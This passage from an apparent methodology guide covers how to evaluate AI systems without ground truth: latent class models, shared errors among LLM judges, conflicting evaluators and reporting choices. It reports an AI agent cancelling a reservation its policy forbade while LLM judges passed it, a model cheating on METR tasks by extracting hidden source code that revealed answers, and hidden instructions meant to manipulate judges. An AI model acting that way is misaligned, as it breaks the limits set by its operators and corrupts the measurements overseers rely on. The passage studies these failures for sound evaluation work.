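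The thesis also suggests that many flawed mathematics benchmarks should give a good estimate of mathematical ability, by the law of large numbers. This is too optimistic if the benchmarks share flaws. Averaging removes errors that vary from one benchmark to the next, but if a model has seen the answers to all of them in training, the average will still be too high.

### Estimating error rates without the truth

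Evaluators can sometimes estimate how accurate several tests are without knowing any of the right answers. They can do this with *latent class models*, which treat the truth about each item as unknown, by finding the error rates that best fit the tests' results. Dawid and Skene published an influential version in 1979 to estimate the error rates of doctors who had assessed the same patients.

The method starts with a guess about each item, such as the majority verdict. It treats the guesses as correct and calculates each test's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each item is to be true or false, giving more weight to the more accurate tests. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing.

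This gives a unique answer only if there are at least as many observations as unknowns. Two yes/no tests produce four combinations of verdicts, whose shares add up to 100%, so only three shares are free to vary. But there are five unknowns: the share of items that are true, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Three tests produce eight combinations, which gives seven free shares for seven unknowns. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two tests can also be enough if evaluators run both in two populations with different shares of true items. If each test's error rates are the same in both populations, there are six observations for six unknowns.

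The claim checker shows how this works in a simple case. Suppose the panel, the checker and the judge each err equally often on true and false claims, and their errors are independent. If two of them have accuracies *a* and *b*, the formula for agreement can be rearranged as:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

Suppose the panel and checker agree on 86% of claims, the panel and judge on 74%, and the checker and judge on 77%. The left-hand sides are then 0.72, 0.48 and 0.54. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2*a* − 1 for the panel. The panel's accuracy is therefore 90%, which makes the checker's 95% and the judge's 80%.

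The same agreements would also fit accuracies of 10%, 5% and 20%, so the evaluator has to assume that the tests are better than chance. This is a weaker assumption than majority voting needs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies a latent class model to repeated verdicts from one language model, and assumes only that the language model accepts correct items more often than incorrect ones. The smallest language model it tested met this condition but still accepted 78.6% of incorrect items. A majority vote over many of that model's verdicts would accept most of the incorrect items.

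The assumption of independent errors is much harder to defend. The tests' errors must be independent among the true items and also among the false ones. If they aren't, the estimates can be badly wrong even when they fit the data perfectly.

Suppose half the claims are false. The panel agrees with the checker on 74% of claims and with the judge on 74%, and the checker and judge agree on 84%. At least two explanations fit these figures:

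| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's accuracy | 79% | 90% |
| Checker's accuracy | 91% | 80% |
| Judge's accuracy | 91% | 80% |
| Correlation between the checker's and judge's errors | 0 | 0.5 |

A model that assumes the tests make errors independently would favor the first explanation. If the second is true, the model ranks the least accurate tests highest because they make the same mistakes. Testing more claims would not show which explanation is true, because both predict the same frequency for each combination of verdicts.

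Specialists could probably tell which explanation is correct by examining ten claims on which the checker and judge agree with each other but not with the panel. The checker and judge should be right on about 97% of such claims under the first explanation and 40% under the second.

The FDA warns that different latent class models can fit the data equally well and still give very different estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It recommends reporting results for a range of models and assumptions.

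*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) does not assume that language models on a panel err independently, because they share training data, benchmarks and training methods. Without that assumption, the models' verdicts yield only a range of possible answers. Using fewer raters makes the problem worse. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies Dawid and Skene's method to only two language models, starting from 400 human labels. With two raters, there are more unknowns than observations however many categories they use, so the results must depend heavily on those human labels and on the study's prior assumptions.

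### What disagreements alone can prove

In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) works out which accuracies are logically possible given the experts' verdicts, without assuming anything about how their errors are related. Two experts who disagree on an answer cannot both be 100% accurate, but if they agree on everything, any accuracy from 0% to 100% remains possible.

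In one of his examples, a classifier labels ten items, four as A and six as B. Suppose that seven items are really A and that only one of the B labels is correct. The other five items labelled B must then be As, which leaves two real As among the items labelled A, so exactly two of the A labels are correct. Before anyone sees the labels, there are 286 possible combinations of the number of real As and the numbers of correct A and B labels. Only 35 of them are consistent with four A labels and six B labels.

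Corrada-Emmanuel uses this reasoning to build alarms that go off when no possible answer key would let every judge meet a required standard. For example, the claim checker and the panel disagree on 130 of 1,000 claims. One of them is wrong each time, so together they make at least 130 mistakes. If a user requires both to be at least 95% accurate, they can make at most 50 mistakes each, or 100 in total, so the alarm goes off. The alarm doesn't show which of the two fell short of the standard.

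He also recommends that researchers change how they report disagreement between experts. An agreement rate of 80% on yes/no questions may sound good, but it means that at least one of the two experts is wrong on 10% or more of the questions. Latent class models give much more precise answers by relying on an assumption that may be false. Corrada-Emmanuel's limits are certain, but they cannot be used to detect when judges who agree are both wrong.

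### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

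Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that, like kappa, corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how accurate the two models are:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Goel and colleagues' similarity measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability a model gives each option as well as its final choice. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with their capability. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers don't think difficulty explains the trend.

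Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a panel of LLM judges. A common way to express this is the effective number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority label of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6.

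The panel's majority vote was right on 72% of items. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous votes were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence. Some evaluators use disagreement among judges to find doubtful items, but as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out, disagreement is zero whenever the panel is unanimous, even if it is wrong. Dawid and Skene's method barely helped, because it also assumes independence. In Kohli's tests, it and a method that weights judges by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct labels.

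Kohli also found that the panel did no better than its best member, which was right 71.8% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. However, an evaluator needs trusted answers to find out which model is best. The nine judges in Kohli's study were right 67.5% of the time on average, so someone picking a judge without knowing which was best would have done better with the panel.

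*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) reports results for newer models used as judges. Each judge had to choose the better of two responses in RewardBench, a dataset for testing such judgements. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, since errors correlated at 0.42 between companies and at 0.40 among three Gemini models.

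Errors in the answer key could explain part of the correlation between the judges' errors. When the key is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer is counted as making the same mistake. Suppose three judges are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, and the key is wrong on 4% of items. Their measured accuracy would be 91%, and their errors would appear to correlate at 0.40. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random and found little effect, but they report this for ten weaker judges with an average accuracy of about 63%. Most of those judges' errors are real, so the effect could be much larger for the three strongest models. Wrong labels also make up a larger share of better models' apparent mistakes, which may exaggerate how much more often those models share errors.

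Ignoring shared errors can make a comparison look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses and tested whether ten judges significantly preferred one side. They found a significant preference in 79% of the draws when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair of responses as one observation. The gap varied by task and was at most two percentage points for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

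A panel of judges can become more varied without becoming more accurate. Adding five weaker models to six strong ones roughly doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models from different companies, because the weaker judges made many more mistakes, even though they were different ones. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be, and recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose the voting method.

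*Odds Law* (2026) has a theorem that helps explain why. If shared influences make judges less accurate on some items but each judge is still right more than half the time, a large enough panel will reach the right answer. Adding judges of the same kind will not help with items that mislead most of them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) is more positive about panels, reporting that the errors of varied models correlate weakly enough for voting to be useful. It focuses on changes to the input, including hidden instructions meant to manipulate a judge. A trick that works on one model may fail on the others, but a plausible false claim can fool them all.

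### Three rewards that gave one ranking

Several scores can also agree because they are nearly the same score. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality*, studied AI systems that turn a photograph into a 3D model, or mesh. They compared automatic scores that take little compute, and that developers could also use as training rewards, with a vision-language model's judgments of images of the mesh.

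One reward used only the mesh's geometry, such as whether its surface has holes. Another combined geometry with a measure of how well the images match the photograph, using fixed weights. For the third, a learning algorithm chose the weights and put nearly all the weight on a single geometric property. The three rewards ranked the meshes in effectively the same way. On 98 new pairs of meshes, each agreed with the judge 52% of the time, about as often as a coin flip would. Asaria and colleagues point out that the three rewards are not independent confirmations.

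The study's reference has a similar weakness. The researchers used two judges, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, which agreed on 83% of pairs, and called them independent families. But InternVL3-8B is built on a Qwen2.5 language model, so the two may share some errors. The researchers also discarded the verdicts, about 26%, that changed when they swapped the order of the meshes. This removes a known bias but probably removes many of the hardest pairs too, which makes agreement look higher. They did not compare either judge with human ratings.

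### Whether evaluators can establish independence

In a well-known 1981 essay, the philosopher William Wimsatt defended using several methods. He calls a result *robust* if several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it agree. Every method relies on assumptions that may be wrong, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if different wrong assumptions all produced the same result. In a standard example from the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin showed that more than a dozen methods, using phenomena as different as radioactivity and the movement of particles in water, gave similar values for Avogadro's number (the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance). This helped persuade sceptics that molecules exist.

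Wimsatt also warned about false robustness. He discussed a set of mathematical models that all implied natural selection between groups of animals is rarely important. The models shared simplifying assumptions that favoured this conclusion, so their agreement was weak evidence for it.

In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009), Jacob Stegenga objects that scientists have no clear way to tell whether two methods are independent. Methods can use different equipment and theories and still share an unnoticed assumption. In a 2017 paper, Stegenga and Tarun Menon argue that methods that rely on different materials or assumptions do not necessarily have statistically independent errors. The results for LLM judges support this argument, since models trained separately by different companies still make many of the same mistakes.

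Evaluators can measure shared errors instead of assuming there are none. They can run all their tests on a set of items with known answers and count how often the tests get the same item wrong. This works better for LLM judges than for many scientific instruments, because judging another thousand items costs little. But the result applies only to the kinds of error in that set, and items with known answers may be unusually easy. The method is also least useful where known answers are scarcest, as with a model's hidden aims.

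Another reply is that independence is a matter of degree. Agreement among three tests with a correlation of 0.5 still raises the probability from 80% to 86%, so agreement is useful evidence even when tests share errors. But an evaluator who cannot estimate the correlation doesn't know whether the figure should be 81% or 98%.

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Jonah Schupbach takes a more practical approach, arguing that a new test adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation for the results so far. Suppose the panel and the LLM judge both accept a figure because the cited source supports it. A rival explanation for their agreement is that the source is wrong. Another LLM judge that reads the same source cannot rule this out, even if a different company built it, but recalculating the figure from the original data can. The evaluator doesn't have to prove that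 the tests are independent in every respect, but the conclusion remains open to rival explanations that nobody has checked.

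## When the tests disagree

When tests give conflicting results, the evaluator has to work out why before deciding which to believe. One of the tests may be wrong, or they may be accurately measuring different things.

### A forbidden cancellation

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from a simulated customer. The agent can read and change a company's database, and a written policy specifies which changes it may make. Im ran 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks 24 times each, half with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and half with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, for a total of 2,160 episodes.

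In one episode, a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The policy forbids it, but the agent cancels anyway and the conversation ends politely. The benchmark's scoring fails the episode because the database ends up in the wrong state, but an LLM judge that reads the conversation passes it.

Im scored all the episodes in four ways and had people label some of them. Each evaluator had different information.

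| Evaluator | Information it had | When it passed an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | The final database and the full answer key | The database and the agent's actions matched the key |
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1 mini) | The customer's situation, the conversation and the agent's database calls | The judge considered the episode a success |
| LLM judge with policy | The same, plus the policy document | The same |
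| Simple rule | The log of database changes, plus one item from the answer key: whether the task called for any change | The agent made a change if the task called for one, and none otherwise |
| Human labellers | The policy, the customer's situation, the conversation and the database changes | They answered three separate questions |

Im ran the judge twice on every episode, and it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes, and even that figure overstates how well it did. The benchmark passed 53% of the episodes, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with it 53% of the time, and the real judge passed about 96%. Corrected for chance, the judge's agreement with the benchmark is a kappa of about 0.07, where 0 means no better than chance. The judge's consistency is also less impressive than it seems, because a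 judge that passed 95% of episodes at random would repeat its verdict about 90% of the time.

Nearly all the disagreements went in the same direction. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

### What the hand labels showed

To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague separately labelled 120 episodes. They chose episodes from both domains and every pattern of disagreement, then weighted them to represent all 2,160. For each episode, they judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had complied with the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone.

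They agreed on 84% of episodes for the first question and 75% for the third. Policy compliance was harder, with 65% agreement at first and 74% after they met and narrowed the definition to the state of things at the end of the conversation. Kappa stayed at about 0.31, so agreement beyond chance hardly improved. They settled the remaining disagreements, 80 of the 360 labels, by discussing the evidence. Im's main conclusions were the same without those labels.

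On whether the agent had handled the request correctly, the benchmark's scoring matched the labels in 82% of episodes, the simple rule in 77% and the judge in 58%. The judge passed an agent that the labellers failed in 40% of all episodes, and failed one that they passed in 2%. On policy compliance, answering "compliant" every time would match the labels in 69% of episodes, and no evaluator did better.

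In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent changed the database when it shouldn't have. The judge passed all 11. Im had shortened long transcripts to save space, so the judge might have missed the relevant part, but with complete transcripts it still passed 10. With the policy document, it passed all 11, whether the transcripts were shortened or complete. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed six of the 11 without the policy. With the policy it passed none, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the labellers considered correct in every respect.

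The simple rule caught all 11 without using a language model, but it could not have missed any. Im counted an episode among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the answer key didn't call for, and the rule fails every such episode. A fairer comparison covers all 53 episodes in which the labellers thought the agent had made the wrong decision about the database. The rule caught 24 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the benchmark's scoring caught 40. Most of the rule's misses were episodes where a change was due but the agent made the wrong one, or made it at the wrong time.

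The rule also had part of the answer key, which the judge did not. Im suggests that a company could supply this information by specifying whether each type of request should lead to a change. That would be difficult for cancellations, because the airline's policy allows some and forbids others. Someone would have to apply the policy to each case, which is the task the agent got wrong.

The benchmark's scoring also misses some policy violations because it checks only the outcome. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks in which Rabinovich and colleagues found that 8% to 17% of agents' database changes were hidden policy violations even when the final state was correct.

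### Four causes and how to tell them apart

Two tests can disagree for at least four reasons, and each requires a different check.

| Cause | Meaning | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | The results would change if someone repeated the tests | Repeat both tests and compare the gap with the variation between runs |
| Different items or conditions | The tests covered different cases, or the system had different information or tools | Run both tests on the same items under the same conditions |
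| Biased proxy | One reference is wrong in a consistent direction | Compare both with trusted labels, including on items where they agree, and count the errors in each direction |
| Different constructs | The tests measure different things, and each may be right | Label each construct separately and see which one each test matches |

It makes sense to start with the first two checks, which usually take less work because they don't require trusted labels. In Im's study, they rule out most explanations. The judge disagreed with itself on 1.8% of episodes and with the benchmark on 43.8%, so random error between runs can't account for the gap. All the evaluators scored the same episodes. Shortened transcripts were a difference in conditions, but restoring the full text changed the judge's agreement with the labels by at most two percentage points.

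The hand labels suggest that the judge is a biased proxy. If it were a good measure of something else, such as policy compliance, it should have matched the labels for that question well, but it did no better than giving the same answer every time. The rule and the benchmark disagree mostly because they measure different things. The rule measures whether the agent changed the database when it should have, and the benchmark also measures whether it made the right change.

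### Hallucination detectors scored in two ways

A hallucination detector estimates whether a model has made up an answer, often from signs of uncertainty, such as how much the answer varies when the model answers the same question several times. To score a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many use ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and count an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3.

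*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares this method with labels from an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, on about 11,600 questions from three datasets. The table shows results for Mistral 7B's answers to one dataset, NQ-Open, which consists of real Google searches. The scores are AUCs for telling wrong answers from right ones.

| Detector | Scored against word overlap | Scored against the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
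| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

The choice of reference changes which detector looks best. eRank, which the researchers adapted themselves, ranks first when word overlap is the reference, but semantic entropy ranks first when the judge is the reference. The paper reports a 45.9% fall in perplexity's score, which is the difference divided by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score, as is usual for a fall, gives 31%. Since a coin flip would score 0.5, the fall could also be described as a loss of about three-quarters of perplexity's advantage over chance.

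Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers to find out which reference was biased. Word overlap and the judge each flagged about 96% of the answers that the people considered wrong. But the people considered only 40% of the answers flagged by word overlap wrong, compared with 74% of those flagged by the judge. Word overlap therefore counts many correct answers as hallucinations.

The main reason seems to be length. If the stored answer is "Paris" and a model replies "The capital of France is the city of Paris", the ROUGE-L score is 0.2, so the reply counts as a hallucination. Several detectors also react to length, so they get credit for flagging long answers that are correct. The researchers found that answer length alone often worked as well as the sophisticated detectors. These detectors' scores and the ROUGE-L reference share a source of error, as the score and its reference did in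 Weon and Kang's study of refusals.

The prompt also contributed to the disagreement. When the researchers showed the models five sample answers, the models replied in a format closer to that of the stored answers. The average drop in eRank's score when switching to the judge then shrank from 17% to 4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 21% to 16% for Mistral.

The judge is not a perfect reference either, since about a quarter of the answers it flagged were correct. The researchers also chose the 200 answers to include many on which the two methods disagreed, so these error rates don't apply to answers in general. Word overlap does not always give detectors higher scores than the judge does. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores of perplexity and semantic entropy were slightly higher with the judge.

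### Two tests of economic benchmarks

Some leaderboards now include benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, such as GDPval. If these measure something that other benchmarks don't, they should be reported separately. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested this in two ways on a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, using 96 model configurations with scores on the same 12 benchmarks, four of which Zhu classed as economic.

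The structural test used factor analysis to look for a separate ability behind the economic benchmarks. A factor counted only if it explained more of the variation in scores than factors in random data typically do. One general factor easily met this standard. The second had a value of 0.91 but needed 1.57, so the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own.

For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. Predictions based on their average explained 77% of the variation, while predictions based on three factors explained 81%, a small but statistically significant improvement. This seems to contradict the structural test because it suggests that a single general score misses something.

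The two results are compatible because the tests check different things. The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks form a group of their own, and the predictive test checks whether the other benchmarks contain useful information that is lost when they are averaged. Using three factors also improved predictions of the eight non-economic benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the improvement on the economic benchmarks is not evidence of a specifically economic ability.

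Zhu adds that 96 configurations are few for the structural test but enough for the predictive one. The predictive result holds for linear models, which fitted the data best, but reverses for models based on decision trees. Zhu did not run a stricter version of the predictive test, which would hide all four economic benchmarks at once so that none could help predict another.

### Testing for an unwanted outcome

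*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test that evaluators can use when they suspect a score measures the wrong thing. The evaluator chooses one or more acceptable proxies for the intended construct and one outcome that the score should not predict. The score passes if it predicts the proxies significantly better than the unwanted outcome.

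One of Coston's examples is a model that uses college grades and admission test results to predict success in law school. The acceptable proxies are first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam, and the unwanted outcomes are gender and race. The test has four steps:

1. Convert the model's score into a probability for each outcome, using separate data to calibrate each conversion.
2. For each student, calculate how far each probability was from what happened.
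3. Rank the outcomes for each student from best predicted (1) to worst predicted (4), and average the rank of the unwanted outcome. If the model predicted all four equally well, the average would be 2.5.
4. Shuffle the outcomes within each student many times to find out how often chance alone gives an average rank as high as the real one.

The model passed on gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for only 2.4%. But it failed on race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. Coston calls such a result inconclusive because a valid model can also fail if the sample is too small.

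Another weakness of the race result is that 93% of the students in these data are white, so anyone can predict race well without knowing anything about a student. Giving every student a 93% probability of being white has an average log loss (a standard penalty for wrong probabilities) of 0.25, compared with 0.69 for the best constant prediction of an evenly split outcome, such as above-median grades. Calibration does not remove this difference, so a score with no information about race could still fail the test.

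The concern about the original model remains even without this effect. Its AUC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race and between 0.63 and 0.76 for the acceptable proxies. But Coston also tested a model trained to hide race, whose predictions had a 0.10 correlation with race, compared with 0.39 for the original. That model failed too, and the high share of white students may be the main reason. A fairer test would compare how much a score improves on the best constant prediction for each outcome.

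The same test could help evaluate hallucination detectors. The acceptable proxy would be people's judgments of whether an answer is wrong, and the unwanted outcome would be whether the answer is longer than average. A detector that predicted length as accurately as it predicted errors would fail.

### Three time horizons for one model

Sometimes results conflict because of a single scoring decision. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

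| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Running the same tasks more often would narrow the intervals but would not make the figures agree, because they measure different things. The 11.3-hour figure measures what the model achieves by permitted means, given its tendency to cheat. It may understate the model's ability, since the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had tried. The 270-hour figure comes from counting a leaked answer as equivalent to doing the work. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so that choice was not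 neutral either.

A better check would be to close the loopholes and rerun those tasks. METR instead used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

### Counting unclear answers both ways

METR's first and last figures resemble the FDA's option of counting unclear results both ways. Suppose the claim checker answered "unclear" in 50 of its 130 disagreements with the panel, 20 on claims the panel marked false and 30 on those it marked true.

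| Treatment of "unclear" | Agreement on the 200 claims the panel marked false | Agreement on the 800 claims the panel marked true |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as "false" | 192 of 200 (96%) | 698 of 800 (87%) |
| Counted as "true" | 172 of 200 (86%) | 728 of 800 (91%) |
| Counted as wrong | 172 of 200 (86%) | 698 of 800 (87%) |
| Left out | 172 of 180 (96%) | 698 of 770 (91%) |

Leaving out the unclear answers gives the best figure in both columns, but no user could achieve both at once. As the first two rows show, a user who treats unclear claims as false will reject more true ones, and one who accepts them will miss more false ones. The third row treats unclear answers most harshly. EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, a page of guidance on reporting medical studies, gives an example of this treatment, in which researchers counted an unclear result as negative if the patient turned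 out to have appendicitis.

If the developer knows what users will do with unclear answers, one row is enough. For instance, if an editor checks every claim that the tool does not mark true, the first row is the right one.

### Ways to report conflicting results

An evaluator whose tests disagree can lead with one measure chosen in advance, show all the results side by side, give a range, or combine the results into a single score.

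A **lead measure** gives readers one number and prevents the evaluator from picking the most flattering result. If the measure turns out to be flawed, the evaluator should still publish it and explain the flaw, as METR did with the 11.3-hour figure.

**Side-by-side results** suit tests that measure different constructs. Im's study would have been much less useful with only one evaluator, since neither the judge's verdicts nor the benchmark's scores show when an agent made a forbidden change. But readers, journalists and marketing departments can then pick whichever figure they like.

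A **range** is useful when the results estimate the same quantity and differ because of a choice that nobody can settle. It is misleading when the tests measure different things, because there is no single true value for the range to contain. It also leaves out random error. METR's estimates run from 11.3 to over 270 hours, but the intervals around them run from 5 to 11,400 hours.

A **composite** can help because people often have to make one decision, such as which model to buy. In Zhu's data, a simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in a hidden one, so a single index captured most of the differences between the models. A buyer who sees 12 separate scores will probably combine them anyway, but less carefully than an evaluator would.

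Apparent disagreements may also make little difference to the decision. In *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?*, Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a quick proxy to choose between ways of planning retail stock orders. The proxy picked the same winner as a full simulation in only 55.0% of cases, but in 79.5% its pick either was that winner or cost practically the same. More than half of the apparent mistakes were therefore practically ties. In the other 20.5% of cases, the proxy's pick was a real mistake, so the researchers do not rely on the proxy alone.

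Averaging is much harder to defend when the components measure different kinds of things. Suppose one customer-service agent completes 90% of requests and makes forbidden changes in 11% of episodes, while another completes 75% and makes forbidden changes in 1%. If the composite is the average of the completion rate and the share of episodes without a forbidden change, the first agent scores higher, 89.5 to 87. If avoiding forbidden changes counts three times as much as completing requests, the second scores higher, 93 to 89.25. The ranking depends on how many completed requests make up for one forbidden change, which the company using the agent has to decide.

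For most evaluations, it is probably best to choose a lead measure in advance and report it first, followed by a table of all the other results. A composite score is reasonable if its parts rank systems similarly and the evaluator publishes the parts and their weights.

### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

An evaluator who tries several references and reports the best result will overstate performance even if every reference is unbiased. Suppose a system has the same true score against four references, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of three points. On average, the highest of the four measured scores will be about three points above the true score. The published confidence interval won't account for this, because it is calculated as if the chosen result were the only one.

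The effect is larger if some references are biased. A developer who tested eRank on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open could truthfully report an AUC of 0.925 against one reference and never mention the 0.678 against another. Readers could not tell that the developer had tried a second reference.

Coston warns against changing models or proxies until the desired result appears, and requires stricter significance thresholds when evaluators run several tests. For example, Coston tested whether COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race. The p-value was 0.0255, which would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. But Coston was running two tests, which lowered the threshold to 0.025, so Coston reported that COMPAS had not passed.

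Zhu had a similar near miss. Zhu planned to test whether adjusting for models' release dates would lower the general factor's share of the variation by at least 15 points. The drop was 14.9 points, and Zhu reported that it did not meet the threshold. Using one configuration per model would have given a drop of 24.1 points, which would have passed. The 95% interval for the 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are consistent with either a pass or a fail. Keeping to the plan at least meant that the result did not determine which analysis came first.

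Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to change a plan. Im's labellers redefined policy compliance after the first round, but they had decided in advance how to handle low agreement, and Im published the labels from both rounds. Im also counted an episode as a pass when the judge's two verdicts on it differed, which could have favoured the main finding. When Im counted these episodes as fails instead, or used only the first verdict, no agreement figure changed by more than 1.8 points.

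### A results table for the claim checker

Suppose the developer decided before testing that the lead measure would be the specialists' review of 230 of the 1,000 claims, adjusted for uneven sampling. The developer also ran four other tests, and the table shows all the results, with invented figures. Each row would still need the seven fields that describe a single number.

| Test | What it measures | Result (95% interval) | Why it may differ from the lead measure |
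|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist review (lead measure) | Accuracy on the 1,000 claims | 90% (84% to 92%) with the 50 "unclear" answers counted as wrong; 95% with them counted as right | – |
| Expert panel | Agreement with a majority vote | 86% (81% to 90%) on claims the panel marked false; 87% (85% to 89%) on claims it marked true | The panel missed 8 of 30 planted false claims |
| LLM judge | Agreement with the judge | 92% (90% to 94%) | The judge and the checker use the same model, so they probably share errors |
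| Author corrections after one year | Share of corrected claims that the checker had marked false | 15 of 24, or 63% (43% to 79%) | There are few corrections, and the errors may be unusually subtle |
| Newspaper trial | Accuracy on claims chosen by reporters, settled by specialists | 44 of 60, or 73% (61% to 83%) | The checker saw one paragraph and had one attempt |

The developer could summarise the table by saying that the checker was right on about 90% of claims in the test and 73% in a small newspaper trial. Specialists provided the reference for both figures, so a biased panel or judge can't explain the gap. The intervals don't overlap, so random error is unlikely to explain it either. The developer could rerun the checker on the reporters' 60 claims, this time with the full reports and five attempts per claim. If accuracy rose to about 90%, the difference in conditions would explain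 the gap. If it stayed near 73%, the reporters' claims were probably harder.

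## Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

Forecasting is a good place to test substitutes for ground truth, because once the outcome of an event is known, anyone can check whether a substitute ranked the forecasters correctly.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

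If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecast is *f*, then:

expected Brier score = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term is the same for every forecaster, because it depends only on how unpredictable the event is. The first term is zero only when the forecast equals *p*, so nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. A score with this property is called *strictly proper*.

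The second term also makes Brier scores hard to compare across sets of questions. A forecaster who knows only the base rate scores about 0.05 on events that happen 5% of the time and 0.25 on events that happen half the time.

### Scoring against the market price

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price estimates the event's probability. If the true probability is 0.8 and the contract trades at $0.60, the market's estimate is too low by 0.2.

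| Forecast | Score against the market | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

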